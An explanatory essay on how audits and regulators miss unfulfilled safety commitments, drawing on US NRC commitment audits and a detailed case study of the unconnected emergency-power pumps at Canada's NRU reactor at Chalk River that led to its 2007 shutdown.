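# Why Audits Miss Unfulfilled Safety Commitments

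## Safety commitments and the audits that check them

A safety commitment is an organisation's recorded promise to take a specific safety measure, whether or not the promise is legally enforceable. Companies that run hazardous technology make such promises to regulators and the public, often because a regulator has raised a concern or because they want permission to change something. Audits are meant to show whether the company did what it promised, but auditors and inspectors can miss a measure that nobody finished, as they did at the Chalk River reactor in Canada.

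Much of the vocabulary comes from American nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors, and its guidance treats commitments as a separate category. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) gives three examples from licensees, the companies that hold reactors' operating licences. One licensee promised not to lift objects above a certain weight near its spent fuel pool until it upgraded the crane. Another promised to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel oil ready for each emergency diesel generator while the NRC temporarily held off enforcing a rule about the generators. A third promised new screens for the emergency sumps of two reactors.

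### Commitments and requirements

A requirement is a measure that a law, licence or order makes legally binding. *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (1999), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's policy organisation, calls a requirement an "obligation" and distinguishes it from a regulatory commitment. A regulatory commitment is an "explicit statement to take a specific action" that the licensee agreed to or volunteered, and submitted in writing on the docket, the regulator's official file.

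The difference matters when a company wants to change the measure. In a notice to licensees, the NRC (2000) set out three levels. Requirements are at the top, and a company may change them only with the NRC's prior approval. The second level consists of documents that every plant must keep, such as the updated final safety analysis report, the official account of the plant's design and safety analyses. The NRC sets rules for what these documents contain and how companies amend and report them. Commitments are at the bottom, and administrative procedures govern changes to them.

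When a company breaks a commitment, the NRC can send it a Notice of Deviation, which is milder than the Notice of Violation it can send for breaking a requirement. In a Notice of Deviation, the NRC describes the failure and asks the company to explain it, list its corrective steps and give a date for finishing them. In 2011, NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that the NRC had not sent a Notice of Deviation over an unfulfilled commitment since 2007.

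A commitment can matter to safety even when its legal standing is weak. NRC policy is to turn a commitment into a requirement when the staff judge it essential to public health and safety, but the inspector general's auditors found cases where this had not happened. One licensee had committed to run its reactor at a lower power than its licence allowed, but the limit had not been made a requirement. NRC managers could imagine a safety problem if the company changed its mind, and an agency lawyer later confirmed that the case had called for a licence amendment. People in the field also disagreed about what a commitment was. The auditors asked 33 people from the NRC, the industry and public interest groups, and about a quarter thought that the NRC could enforce a commitment.

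Artificial intelligence companies make similar promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Each passage that promises a specific measure is a safety commitment, whether or not a law also requires the measure.

### The life of a commitment

The promise about sump screens illustrates the stages. After a pipe break, a reactor's emergency sump collects the escaped cooling water so that pumps can recirculate it, and screens keep debris out of the pumps. The NRC wrote to the operators of all pressurised water reactors, a common design, about a concern with these sumps. In response, the licensee promised to install new screens in both units, make related modifications, and change its procedures.

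The Nuclear Energy Institute advises companies to designate the people who may commit the company's resources. It also advises them to tell the NRC that a spoken statement, such as one made to an inspector, is only an intention until one of those people submits it in writing.

The company then enters the promise in its tracking system, which records each commitment's owner, due date and status. The company alone is responsible for this record. In 2011 the NRC had no systematic record of its own, and its project managers, who handle licensing for particular plants, could not independently list everything a licensee had promised. Licensee staff and project managers estimated that each plant made only three to ten new commitments a year.

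Someone must be responsible for keeping the promise, and because it has three parts, responsibility may well be split among engineers for the screens, a maintenance crew for the modifications, and an operations department for the procedures. In an office instruction for its own staff, the NRC (2013) says auditors should look closely at whether the company promised to perform an action, such as modifying the plant, or only to initiate one, such as submitting a modification request. The promise here was to install new screens, so an engineer who only files a request for them has not fulfilled it.

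Closure means marking a commitment as complete in the tracking system, which doesn't change the sump itself. The person who closes the item may have seen the new screens, seen a signed work order, or taken a colleague's word.

Many commitments also have to stay in force after closure. Years later, an engineer may rewrite one of the changed procedures without knowing that a promise to the regulator depends on it. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore suggests that companies annotate their procedures, and NRC auditors check that staff would recognise that such a change needs evaluation. The promise about fuel oil consists almost entirely of this stage, because the company must keep 25,000 gallons on hand until the NRC's temporary permission expires.

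### Who checks, and on what evidence

Line managers check first and most often because they are responsible for the work, which also means they are judging their own department. They normally look at status reports, overdue items and completed work orders, and walk past the equipment.

An internal audit is a check by people inside the organisation who do not manage the work they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's worldwide rules, describe internal auditing as an independent and objective service that evaluates governance, risk management and control processes. This covers more than whether one promised screen is in place. Internal auditors choose what to audit based on risk, interview staff, read records and run tests. Afterwards, they must confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions.

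In 2011, the NRC assessed how well licensees controlled their commitments through a separate audit every three years, not through its inspection programme. Under the NRC instruction of 2013, the project manager asks the licensee for its list of open, closed and changed commitments four to six weeks before the visit, and searches the NRC's own archive for others. The project manager picks at least ten and, where possible, tells the licensee two weeks ahead which ones they are and what documents to have ready. The audit takes about 60 hours, including travel and writing the report. Regional inspectors separately verify the commitments a licensee makes when it applies to extend a reactor's licence.

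A special review is a regulator's one-off inspection or inquiry into a particular matter, outside its routine inspections. An accident, a complaint or a pending licensing decision may prompt one. The NRC instruction allows a similar check on a smaller scale. In limited cases, a branch chief may ask a regional office to verify that a company has completed certain commitments. Reviewers can investigate in more depth than a routine visit allows and use any kind of evidence, but they focus on the matter that prompted the review. A team investigating a fire, for example, may have no reason to open the file on sump screens.

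All these checkers draw on the same few kinds of evidence. GAO's *Requirements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, distinguishes testimonial evidence, which auditors get by asking people; documentary evidence, which already exists in letters, records and databases; and physical evidence, which auditors get by inspecting or observing directly. Auditors also run tests, such as repeating a calculation or starting a pump to see whether it works. Physical verification means checking the equipment, software or practice itself instead of the documents that describe it, so it includes starting the pump but not repeating the calculation on paper.

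GAO considers evidence generally more reliable when auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly, and when it comes from an unbiased outsider rather than the managers under audit. It adds that these comparisons do not determine whether evidence is good enough for a given purpose. An auditor who looks at a sump screen can confirm that it is there, but may need the design drawings to know whether it is the right one. NRC auditors mainly review documents: procedure revisions, work orders, training plans, calculations and drawings. Under the instruction, the project manager decides whether to make physical checks.

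### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose an outsider who has only the company's original letter learns that the old screens were still in place on the due date for the new ones. There are four possible explanations.

Non-completion means that the promised work has not been done, although the commitment is past its due date or has been declared complete. The term covers both items that are visibly overdue in the tracking system and items that were closed by mistake, and it applies regardless of motive.

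Late completion means that the company missed the due date but did the work afterwards. On the due date the work was still not done, so someone has to check again later to distinguish late completion from non-completion.

A company may also change a commitment openly, by postponing, altering or dropping it through a procedure that leaves a record. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidelines, the licensee asks, among other things, whether the change affects safety and whether the NRC relied on the original promise. Depending on the answers, it informs the NRC beforehand, mentions the change in a periodic report, or need not notify the NRC at all. An auditor who asks will therefore find a written evaluation with reasons, even if the NRC was never told of the change. The NRC may respond to a new date with only a telephone call and a memo to file, so an outsider who has only the original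 letter could easily mistake a legitimate change for a broken promise.

Evasion means deliberately keeping reviewers from learning that work is unfinished. A false entry in the tracking system is not enough to prove evasion, because an honest mistake can produce the same entry. Proof requires evidence of knowledge and intent, such as a message showing that the person who closed the item knew the work was unfinished. The Institute of Internal Auditors also includes intent in its definition of fraud.

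A safety commitment can go unfulfilled for decades without anyone concealing it. In 2007, an NRC inspection found that a licensee had never completed the work for a safety-significant commitment from 1979, and the NRC issued a Notice of Deviation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General cited the case as an example of how people can overlook or forget commitments when the regulator does not track them.

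### Five conditions for detection

For an audit to detect an uncompleted commitment in a way that can lead to a remedy, all five of the following conditions must hold. Each condition comes with an invented example of it failing. In every example, a chemical company has promised its regulator that it will install gas alarms in a storage hall, and a crew has mounted the alarms on the wall but never wired them up.

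1. The commitment is on the list. The commitment list, which auditors call the universe, is the set of commitments from which an auditor draws a sample, and it must contain the promise in question. *The company promised the alarms in a letter that nobody entered in the tracking system, and the auditor works only from the tracking system.*
2. The commitment is sampled. The auditor must select it from the list for examination. *The auditor picks ten commitments out of sixty, and the alarms are not among them.*
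3. The test reaches the work itself. The auditor's evidence must bear on whether the promised work is done, and not merely on whether someone has recorded it as done. *The auditor reads a signed work order for the alarms and never visits the hall, where the cables hang loose.*
4. The gap is classed as a breach. The auditor must judge that what exists falls short of what the company promised, and record the shortfall as such. *The auditor sees the loose cables but files them under routine maintenance, because the letter said "install" and the alarms are on the wall.*
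5. The finding reaches someone who can act. A person with the authority and means to get the work done, or to compel it, must learn of the shortfall. *The auditor reports the unwired alarms only to the hall supervisor, who has no budget for an electrician.*

Each condition depends on the ones before it. An auditor cannot sample a commitment that is not on the list, or test one that is not in the sample. If any of the first four conditions fails, the audit report does not record the broken commitment, and its readers cannot tell which condition failed or whether any did. A failure of the fifth leaves a written record, although it may be filed away and ignored.

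The requirements of the third condition depend on the promise. If a company promised to revise a procedure, the revised procedure is the promised work, so the auditor only has to read it. If the company promised that operators would follow a new procedure, the auditor has to find out whether they follow it.

The fourth condition depends on judgement even when the facts are clear. A finding is a shortcoming that an audit records, usually graded by importance. The Institute of Internal Auditors defines it as a gap between what should exist (the criteria) and what the auditor observes (the condition). Its standards require internal auditors to report significant risks as findings, but let them decide whether to do the same for lesser risks. An auditor who interprets the promise narrowly or considers the gap minor may therefore follow the rules and still record no finding.

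For the fifth condition, the same standards require the head of internal audit to send results to people who can ensure they get due consideration. If managers then miss an agreed date without making progress, the auditors must obtain an explanation, and the head of internal audit must decide whether senior management has, by delay or inaction, accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates. In the NRC's three-yearly audits, the project manager asks the company to enter any discrepancy in its own programme for correcting faults, and also refers safety concerns to a branch chief, who can bring in the agency's enforcement office.

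## The unfinished safety upgrade at the Chalk River reactor

The National Research Universal (NRU) reactor started up in 1957 at Chalk River, Ontario. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, used it to test nuclear fuel and to make medical isotopes, radioactive materials that hospitals need for many scans. On 23 December 2005, AECL told its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), that seven promised safety upgrades were fully operational. But AECL had not connected two of the main cooling pumps to the reactor's new emergency power supply, although its project plan had included the connection since 1993. CNSC inspectors noted in April 2006 that tests of the connecting equipment were incomplete, but the CNSC did not press AECL about the connection until November 2007.

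Most of the evidence comes from *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008), a report by the consulting firm Talisman International. The CNSC hired Talisman in December 2007, and AECL planned to hire it under a separate contract, according to an announcement carried by Electricity Forum. Talisman read both organisations' documents and interviewed current and former staff. Its clients asked it to look for lessons about processes rather than individual shortcomings, so the report is more reliable on what each side wrote than on anyone's motives.

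### Why the pumps needed another power supply

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep coolant moving through the core to remove that heat. NRU had eight main pumps for its heavy-water coolant. AECL's chief nuclear officer, Brian McGee, told a parliamentary committee in early 2008 that four of them, including pumps 4 and 5, could run on the ordinary grid or on a backup system of diesel generators and batteries (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #13 for Natural Resources in the 39th Parliament*).

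A severe earthquake could cut off grid power and damage ordinary backup equipment at the same time. AECL therefore planned a third power supply, with its own generators and batteries, that would keep working after an earthquake or a fire elsewhere in the building. It would power the other six upgrades and pumps 4 and 5, which cool the core after a shutdown and circulate emergency cooling water if the reactor loses coolant.

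To make the connection, AECL needed earthquake-resistant motor starters, the devices that feed current to a pump's motor. It first planned to show that the existing starters were strong enough, but by September 1998 it had concluded that they had to be replaced. The new starters would contain switches that automatically transferred the pumps to the emergency supply.

The two organisations never agreed on how much safety the connection added. In 1993, AECL estimated that the emergency supply as a whole would cut the frequency of core damage after certain power failures from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of 500, if the core could survive for 30 minutes without pumping. According to Talisman International's timeline, a CNSC email of November 2007 put the figure at 1.3 × 10⁻³ without the missing equipment. AECL's analysis, which assumed that the equipment was in place, gave 6.15 × 10⁻⁹. AECL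 concluded that month that the reactor still had adequate safety margins. The CNSC had not approved AECL's risk analysis, and the two sides had no agreed threshold for acceptable risk, so neither could use risk estimates to settle the disagreement.

### How the pumps dropped out of the upgrades

AECL told the regulator about the seven upgrades in December 1992 and expected to finish them in 1995 or 1996. Besides the emergency power supply, they included a second shutdown system, new emergency core cooling and flood protection for the main pumps. In 1998 the CNSC made it a condition of the reactor's licence that AECL complete the upgrades by 31 October 2000. The condition referred to a section of AECL's annual safety review that mentioned more reliable power for pumps 4 and 5. AECL missed the deadline, and the CNSC left the condition out of the next licence.

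AECL had also told the regulator that it would not run NRU after 2005 under any circumstances. But the two new reactors that were to take over isotope production ran years late, and AECL applied to keep NRU going. CNSC staff wanted the upgrades finished in return. In November 2005 the CNSC added condition 13.1 to the licence, which required AECL to demonstrate by 31 December that all seven upgrades were "fully operational". AECL and CNSC staff agreed by letter that "fully operational" meant AECL had completed the tests, met the acceptance criteria, and confirmed that each system could do its job. The licence did not define the seven upgrades or, this time, refer to a document that did.

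By then AECL had separated the pump connection from the rest of the work. In September 2004, someone entered the new starters in AECL's tracking system as a non-regulatory item under an environmental programme, with a target date of March 2005. Between April and June 2005, NRU managers decided to track the connection separately from the upgrades. Talisman International found no document that gave their reasons. A project procedure required a licensing review of any change in scope, but the managers did not consider this a change in scope, so no review took place.

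At this point, the commitment was not on AECL's list of regulatory items, so the first condition for detection was not met for anyone who relied on that list. American commitment auditors start from a similar list and would also have had no reason to pick the starters.

On 14 April 2005, AECL's corporate quality assurance auditors reported on the oversight of the NRU upgrades and mentioned neither the pump connection nor the starters. The next day, AECL sent the CNSC a licence application. In an attached report, it described the starters for pumps 4 and 5 as the only significant upgrade work remaining. The auditors may have worked from an incomplete list, skipped the connection or thought it minor. The omission is consistent with a failure of any of the first four conditions.

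In the autumn, AECL staff argued about the deadline by email. One wrote on 19 September that the starters would not be in place until after the end of the year. On 5 October, staff discussed whether they could meet the CNSC's proposed condition, and one wrote that the starters were a late addition and should not count towards the December date. On 13 October, someone asked whether the CNSC knew that AECL was leaving the starters out. The person who replied said that the starters were not part of the upgrades, but did not say whether the CNSC knew.

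The Commission, the appointed panel that decides on licences, held a public hearing five days later. Its president noticed that the slides from AECL and the CNSC staff did not match, and asked whether both sides understood what AECL had to do. Another member asked whether the condition was specific enough for the Commission to check later whether AECL had met it. AECL answered that "we believe the two lists are pretty well aligned", and a CNSC official called the term "seven upgrades" "explicitly clear". Yet in a document for the same hearing, CNSC staff listed the starters for pumps 4 and 5 as the only significant work remaining on the upgrades. The members therefore had this information in writing, but Talisman International does not record anyone pointing it out to them at the hearing.

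AECL put the emergency power supply into service that month with the pumps unconnected. Its staff signed completion certificates without listing any exceptions, although the approved modification included backup power for the pumps. The drawings and procedures also showed the whole job as finished. Talisman International concluded that the people who signed had either not verified all the work or not written down what was missing. This closure led to AECL's letter of 23 December.

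### The inspection of 2006

CNSC staff inspected the upgrades from 20 February to 1 March 2006. They chose two of the seven for detailed examination, including the emergency power supply, so the pumps were in the sample. The inspectors concentrated on AECL's processes for managing design, purchasing, construction and testing, but they still came across the gap. They reported on 20 April that the tests of the new starters and transfer switches for pumps 4 and 5 were not complete (finding 4.9.1.8).

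The finding describes unfinished tests, but AECL had not installed the starters on those pumps, and members of the inspection team knew there was no connection. The third condition, that the test reaches the work itself, was therefore met, at least in substance.

The fourth condition, that the gap is classed as a breach, was not met. The inspectors cited condition 13.1 in the summary of their report. Under the CNSC's procedure, they should then have used a flow chart to help them decide which deficiencies called for an action notice or a directive. A directive is the most serious category, a written request to correct a failure to comply with a licence condition, regulation or similar obligation. According to Talisman International, the inspectors did not use the flow chart or record whether the unfinished starters violated the licence. Talisman concluded that they had not fully understood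 whether a violation had occurred.

A general directive on testing required AECL to show by tests that all seven upgrades met their requirements, and to produce a document matching each requirement to a test. AECL answered in December 2006 with a report on its testing of the emergency power supply. It had completed 72 test procedures for individual components and five of the seven for the working system. The other two concerned the new starters, and AECL said it would complete them after installation. It described the starters as an addition to the original project.

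In the letter accompanying the inspection report, the CNSC came closer to calling the gap a breach. It told AECL that the upgrades could not count as fully operational until AECL had dealt with the related directives and action notices. AECL replied on 31 May that it was convinced the upgrades were already fully operational, and the CNSC took no enforcement action.

Several pressures made it easier not to pursue the matter further. The starters were one item in an inspection that produced 85 findings, ten directives, five action notices and two recommendations. The licence would expire at the end of July 2006, and from mid-2005 to mid-2006 CNSC and AECL staff were preparing for or attending about one Commission meeting a month. The CNSC had also changed managers and moved key staff from the upgrades to other licensing work. Its inspectors, apart from those based at Chalk River, had only brief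 training. If they had called the gap a violation, the CNSC could have fined AECL only by asking the Department of Justice to go to court, which it seldom did.

The fifth condition, that the finding reaches someone who can act, was not met inside the CNSC either. In 2006, CNSC supervisors learned from an internal paper that AECL was treating the pump connection as separate from the upgrades. In June, staff proposed raising the upgrades on the second day of the licence hearing, and one staff member asked in an email about the staff's position on enforcement. At that hearing, on 28 June, the staff told the Commission members that they lacked assurance the upgrades would work with high reliability. They presented the problems mainly as quality assurance matters and did not mention the starters. AECL had told the members in April that the seven upgrades were complete.

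The Commission renewed the licence in July for 63 months, citing the "recently completed safety upgrades" in its reasons. Talisman International found that the members had heard about serious concerns with the upgrades, but that nobody had specifically told them the pumps lacked the connection.

### Why the work stayed unfinished

AECL was still working on the starters, but slowly. When its engineers tried one on a less critical pump, they found a problem with the starting current. The manufacturer did not solve it, which left the job to NRU's own electrical engineers, who already had too much to do. The operators wanted a trial lasting months before anyone worked on pumps 4 and 5.

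The inspection then made the delay worse. AECL needed to answer the directives and action notices before the licence hearings, so NRU staff moved almost all the people and resources available for the upgrades to that task. The inspectors had recorded the missing starter connection only as a finding, which both organisations treated as less important. NRU managers also took the CNSC's lack of concern as confirmation that the connection was not a requirement. The connection was already late before the inspection, so the inspection explains why it stayed unfinished after early 2006 but not why AECL missed the original date.

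The people who ran the reactor also doubted that the connection would help. They trusted the grid, the existing diesels and the batteries. They thought a severe earthquake was very unlikely and that new switches on two vital pumps might fail in new ways. They may have weighed these risks wrongly, but they could defend their judgement on engineering grounds. As a result, nobody in the operating organisation was pushing for the work.

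AECL's Safety Review Committee disagreed with them. This internal body, which oversaw the upgrades, had approved the emergency supply's other connections in May 2005 without those to the starters. When it realised in early 2006 that the pump connections had still not been made, it asked NRU staff for a schedule. In its quarterly report that April, it called the missing starters a weakness in the safety case, the formal argument that the reactor is safe. In May it asked the project to review its resources and priorities to shorten the "time at risk", and in July it discussed the matter again.

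None of this changed the managers' priorities, and the committee did not take the dispute to AECL's corporate management. In August 2006 the committee approved a safety document in which AECL said the pump connections were incomplete. Talisman International recommended that the committee bring in experts from outside AECL, put important safety issues first in its reports, and be more assertive in getting answers from line managers. The committee knew about the gap and judged it important, so it had met the first four conditions by its own efforts, and only the fifth was unmet. The site managers who heard the committee's warnings could have done the work but were not persuaded that it was urgent, and the executives who could have overruled them did not get a clear account of the problem.

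Another internal check, in June 2006, came close to finding the cause. AECL assessed how it handled regulatory issues and concluded that it did not track them effectively enough and did not always ask for clarification when the CNSC's expectations were unclear. Both weaknesses applied to the pumps. But nobody recorded them in AECL's programme for correcting faults. Doing so would have led to a wider search for cases.

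In March 2007 someone removed the starters from the tracking system, and an "environmental panel" took over responsibility for following them. After that, no major AECL tracking system listed them.

### Discovery and shutdown

On 5 November 2007, the CNSC inspector based at Chalk River read in an operating manual for the reactor's electrical system that pumps 4 and 5 were not connected to the emergency supply. The inspector expressed surprise, and AECL confirmed the fact in writing two days later. The discovery did not involve a physical inspection. AECL had issued the manual in June 2007 and had been telling CNSC staff the same thing in letters since March 2006. This time, the inspector treated the statement as a problem and took it to senior managers at both AECL and the CNSC.

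The reactor shut itself down automatically on 16 November, and AECL restarted it the same day. CNSC staff knew about the pumps by then and let the restart go ahead. A few days later AECL shut the reactor down for scheduled maintenance. CNSC staff recommended against starting it again, and on 22 November AECL agreed to keep the reactor off while installing the starters. AECL also prepared a case for running with only one pump connected. The CNSC said this would need a licence amendment, which only the Commission could grant, and that AECL had to submit a full safety case first.

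Meanwhile, hospitals were running short of isotopes. NRU made molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most. Half of any supply decays within 66 hours, so nobody can build up a large reserve. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Karen Gulenchyn, who headed nuclear medicine at two hospital groups in Hamilton, told the parliamentary committee that for about 10 per cent of the postponed examinations, the delay could have seriously harmed patients. She and her colleagues estimated that for another 50 per cent it could have delayed treatment or caused unnecessary suffering, and that the rest could safely wait.

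On 11 and 12 December, Parliament passed an Act that allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days under certain conditions. AECL finished connecting pump 5 on 14 December, restarted the reactor on 16 December and resumed isotope deliveries two days later. It connected pump 4 on 1 February 2008.

AECL needed about three weeks to connect the first pump once it gave the job priority. It had already bought and tested the starters, and the missing materials its purchasing staff listed in November were mostly wire, connectors, fasteners and similar parts. This supports Talisman International's view that AECL could have corrected the problem much earlier if the 2006 inspectors had reported a possible violation. AECL and the regulator might instead have agreed on a new date, as they had several times before.

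### Whether AECL concealed the gap

AECL made contradictory statements to the CNSC over about two years, which raises the question of evasion. The most important statements appear below.

| Date | Statements that the upgrades were complete | Statements that disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | | Starters for pumps 4 and 5 are the only significant upgrades work remaining |
| 23 December 2005 | All seven upgrades are fully operational | |
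| March 2006 | The seven upgrades are complete | The emergency supply has its connections, except to the motors of pumps 4 and 5 |
| 31 May 2006 | AECL is convinced that the upgrades are fully operational | |
| 15 June 2006 | | All upgrades have their connections, except for the two pump motors |
| 23 June 2006 | All upgrades meet the agreed conditions | |
| July and August 2006 | | Replacement and testing of the starters are still in progress |
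| March 2007 | Pumps 4 and 5 have the new starters (safety analysis report) | Installation and testing will continue in 2007 (annual safety review) |

The disclosures are strong evidence against a plan to deceive CNSC staff. The same AECL director signed the letters of 23 December 2005 and 15 June 2006 and addressed both to the same CNSC project officer. Someone who wanted to hide the gap from the officer would hardly have described it to the officer in writing six months later.

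McGee told the parliamentary committee that AECL "didn't try to misdirect or mislead". He said people at AECL understood the commitment as installing the seven upgrades and connecting the emergency supply to the other six, and saw the pump connection as an "enhancement". The December 2005 letter was correct on that reading. He also said he was dissatisfied that AECL had not done the work sooner.

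The CNSC's president, Linda Keen, had rejected this reading at a public meeting on 6 December 2007. She said that power for the pumps had always been a required part of the upgrades, and that the CNSC would have ordered a shutdown if AECL had not kept the reactor off. The government later dismissed her.

The documents support Keen on the scope of the promise. Talisman International found that AECL had consistently included the pumps in its descriptions of the emergency power supply from April 1993 to July 2005, and that no project document supported the idea of an enhancement. AECL did add the replacement of the starters after the project began, but it had known since 1998 that it could not make the promised connection without replacing them, which is hard to reconcile with calling the replacement a late addition in 2005. The documents support McGee on disclosure, because AECL told CNSC staff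 about the gap several times.

Even the review team described the legal status of the promise inconsistently. Its main conclusions called the installation of the upgrades a licensee commitment, "although it was not a specific licence condition", but elsewhere it wrote of an apparent licence violation from 1 January 2006. The inconsistency probably comes from the vague wording of condition 13.1, which required completion of "all 7" upgrades without listing what they contained.

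Two pieces of evidence are harder to reconcile with AECL's account. In an email exchange in October 2005, at least one person at AECL saw that the CNSC might not know about the exclusion, yet five days later AECL told the Commission members that the two lists matched. That would be evidence of evasion if the person who spoke at the hearing knew of the exclusion and expected the members to misunderstand, but the emails do not establish either point. Then, in its safety analysis report of March 2007, AECL described the pumps as already having the new starters. The enhancement theory cannot explain that statement, which is false on either reading of the promise. But AECL habitually wrote such documents as if planned equipment were in place, and it corrected the error in another submission the same month, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit.

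There is therefore a strong case that AECL was honest with CNSC staff about the unfinished work, and a weaker case that it was honest with the Commission members. AECL told the members in 2006 that the upgrades were complete and did not explain that it no longer counted the pumps as part of them. But CNSC staff who knew about the gap did not tell the members either, and it would be odd to assume that AECL's silence was deliberate concealment while the staff's was an oversight.

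### The Auditor General's examination

The Auditor General of Canada also examined AECL in these years, through a type of statutory audit called a special examination. Most companies owned by the federal government undergo one at least every five years. It assesses whether a company's systems and practices give reasonable assurance that it safeguards its assets, manages its resources economically and efficiently, and operates effectively. It is different from a special review, which a regulator conducts.

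The auditors worked from September 2006 to March 2007 and presented their report to AECL's board on 5 September 2007, two months before the resident inspector read the manual. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Natural Resources in the 39th Parliament*, the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, confirmed that the examination had not covered the licence dispute. Her office had excluded everything within the CNSC's mandate and made no technical assessment of safety at the nuclear research facilities. She said in her opening remarks, also on openparliament.ca, that nobody had told her staff about any compliance problem at NRU. The examination did report serious problems at AECL, including the late replacement reactors and the ageing facilities at Chalk River, but the pumps were outside its scope.

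It made sense to leave nuclear safety to the nuclear regulator, but this meant that the Auditor General's examination could not make up for the CNSC's inaction. Fraser's auditors found that AECL and the CNSC met monthly to discuss regulatory matters and kept minutes. Asked whether those minutes should have given warning of the crisis, Fraser said that one would have expected so, but that the events came after the period her office had examined. The shutdown did come later, but AECL had already disclosed the gap to CNSC staff in letters of June, July and August 2006, shortly before the examination began.

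### What the review recommended and what followed

Talisman International traced the events to oversight that was "expert based" and not "process based" in both organisations. The reviewers meant a culture of informality in which experienced people decided for themselves what mattered and how to follow it up, when they should have used formal procedures to set requirements, track them and confirm compliance. The CNSC, for example, had no formal system for tracking commitments or inspection findings. When staff changed jobs, as many did during the 15 years of the upgrades, their successors could not easily see which commitments and findings were still open.

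This diagnosis fits the tracking failures well but explains only part of the case. AECL already had procedures for reviewing scope changes and certifying completed work, and the CNSC had its flow chart, but people did not follow them. More procedures would help only if staff had to use them. In June 2006, AECL introduced a reasonable procedure for managing regulatory commitments but did not make it mandatory. The Safety Review Committee's members were experts and were right about the gap, but they needed a reliable way to take their disagreement to executives.

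Dalton (2008), in *‘Lessons Learned’ Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15 Recommendations*, reported the summary list when the review came out in July 2008. Several of the detailed recommendations correspond closely to the conditions that failed:

- AECL and the CNSC should agree on a list of all open commitments and track them formally.
- AECL should have someone independently verify the physical installation before it accepts a modification as complete, and should close a commitment only after that.
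- CNSC inspectors should state in every report whether they found a licence violation, and how significant it is for safety.
- Both organisations should have a process for taking unresolved disagreements to senior managers.
- The CNSC should seek the power to impose fines itself.

The two organisations accepted much of this and had begun some of it by the time the report appeared. In April 2008, AECL decided to track its regulatory commitments with a single procedure. It said its new rules for engineering changes required staff to walk through the plant and check installed equipment before declaring a job complete. It promised to investigate why its quality assurance staff had missed the gap. The CNSC hired its own lawyers in May 2008, did a follow-up audit of the seven upgrades at the end of that month, and promised a tracking system for its higher-risk commitments by 30 September.

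Later changes at the CNSC match other recommendations, though the NRU case may not have caused them. The Government of Canada has reported that every existing nuclear power plant received a streamlined licence and a handbook clarifying the licence's requirements. According to a separate government account, these handbooks also contain criteria for verifying compliance with licence conditions. Such a handbook for NRU could have settled in advance whether the seven upgrades included the pumps.

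The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) can now also impose financial penalties itself. It did so after an August 2023 inspection found gaps in fire protection at the Whiteshell nuclear site, as reported in the North Renfrew Times article *CNL hit with “penalty” over Whiteshell shutdown*. In a more recent review of its own inspection work, the CNSC concluded that it could still improve how it tracks inspection information, including the documents that licensees submit.

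## The view that auditors sample incomplete lists and rarely inspect the work

The simplest explanation for a missed commitment is that the auditors followed poor procedures. They worked from a list that left the commitment out, checked only a handful of items, and accepted a signed form as proof of the work. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or biased, or misreading the promise. If this view is right, the first three conditions for detection fail for ordinary reasons, and a regulator could fix most of the problem with a complete list, a larger sample and a rule that auditors inspect the work.

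AECL had filed its pump starters as a non-regulatory item, which fits the claim that auditors sample incomplete lists. But one reactor is not enough to show whether such gaps are common. Better evidence comes from the United States, where the NRC's inspector general studied how the agency's project managers audited commitments.

### How project managers chose and checked commitments

The NRC Office of the Inspector General did this work between October 2010 and May 2011. Its auditors interviewed 54 NRC staff, along with people from the industry and a public interest group. They read all 88 commitment audit reports the NRC published between January 2004 and February 2009. They also watched project managers carry out three audits, two at power plants and one at NRC headquarters.

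Twenty project managers explained how they found the commitments to sample from. Eight searched only ADAMS, the NRC's electronic document archive. Four relied on their own lists, and five combined their own list with an archive search. Only three used the archive together with a list from the company.

Each of these sources has its own gap. Companies did not always label their commitments, so someone searching the archive could overlook a promise in the middle of a long letter. A personal list may disappear when the project manager changes jobs. The company's list omits any commitments the company forgot to enter. Comparing it with the archive would expose these omissions, but most of the project managers did not describe doing so.

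In one of the audits that the inspector general's auditors watched, the project manager had left out every commitment from an entire year between the plant's first and second audits. When the auditors pointed this out, the project manager saw no need to enlarge the sample, because the company did its own internal audits.

Staff also disagreed about what checking meant. About half of the project managers said they would not physically or visually inspect whether a company had carried out its commitments, but all the branch chiefs interviewed, who supervised them, thought project managers should. In the two audits at plants, one project manager only confirmed that the company had completed a commitment, while the other asked for further documents to make sure that the company had made the right changes and had updated everything else the commitment affected.

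Both differences were possible because the NRC had left these choices open. Under the 2009 instruction then in force, the NRC asked for a sample of about ten commitments from the previous three years and for physical verification "where appropriate", but did not specify which sources to search. The inspector general called this guidance incomplete and imprecise, and recommended a checklist of sources and clear expectations about how deep an audit should go.

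Project managers could not consult a central list either, because the NRC had none. Its managers saw no need for one because they thought staff should not rely on commitments when making regulatory decisions. Some staff did so anyway. In one case, the NRC allowed a plant to keep its emergency diesel generators out of service for longer than before. A technical reviewer and an agency lawyer both said that a commitment to modify a circuit breaker had been necessary for that approval. If the company had forgotten the modification, the NRC would have had no record of its own to check.

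Attitudes towards commitments may have made thorough checks seem less worthwhile. Of the 54 NRC staff, 28 regarded a commitment as a low-level promise, and seven of them called it a "gentleman's agreement" or "icing on the cake". Most of those asked about enforcement also thought the NRC could not enforce commitments. A project manager with 60 hours for the whole audit might reasonably spend little of that time crawling behind a pump to check such a promise.

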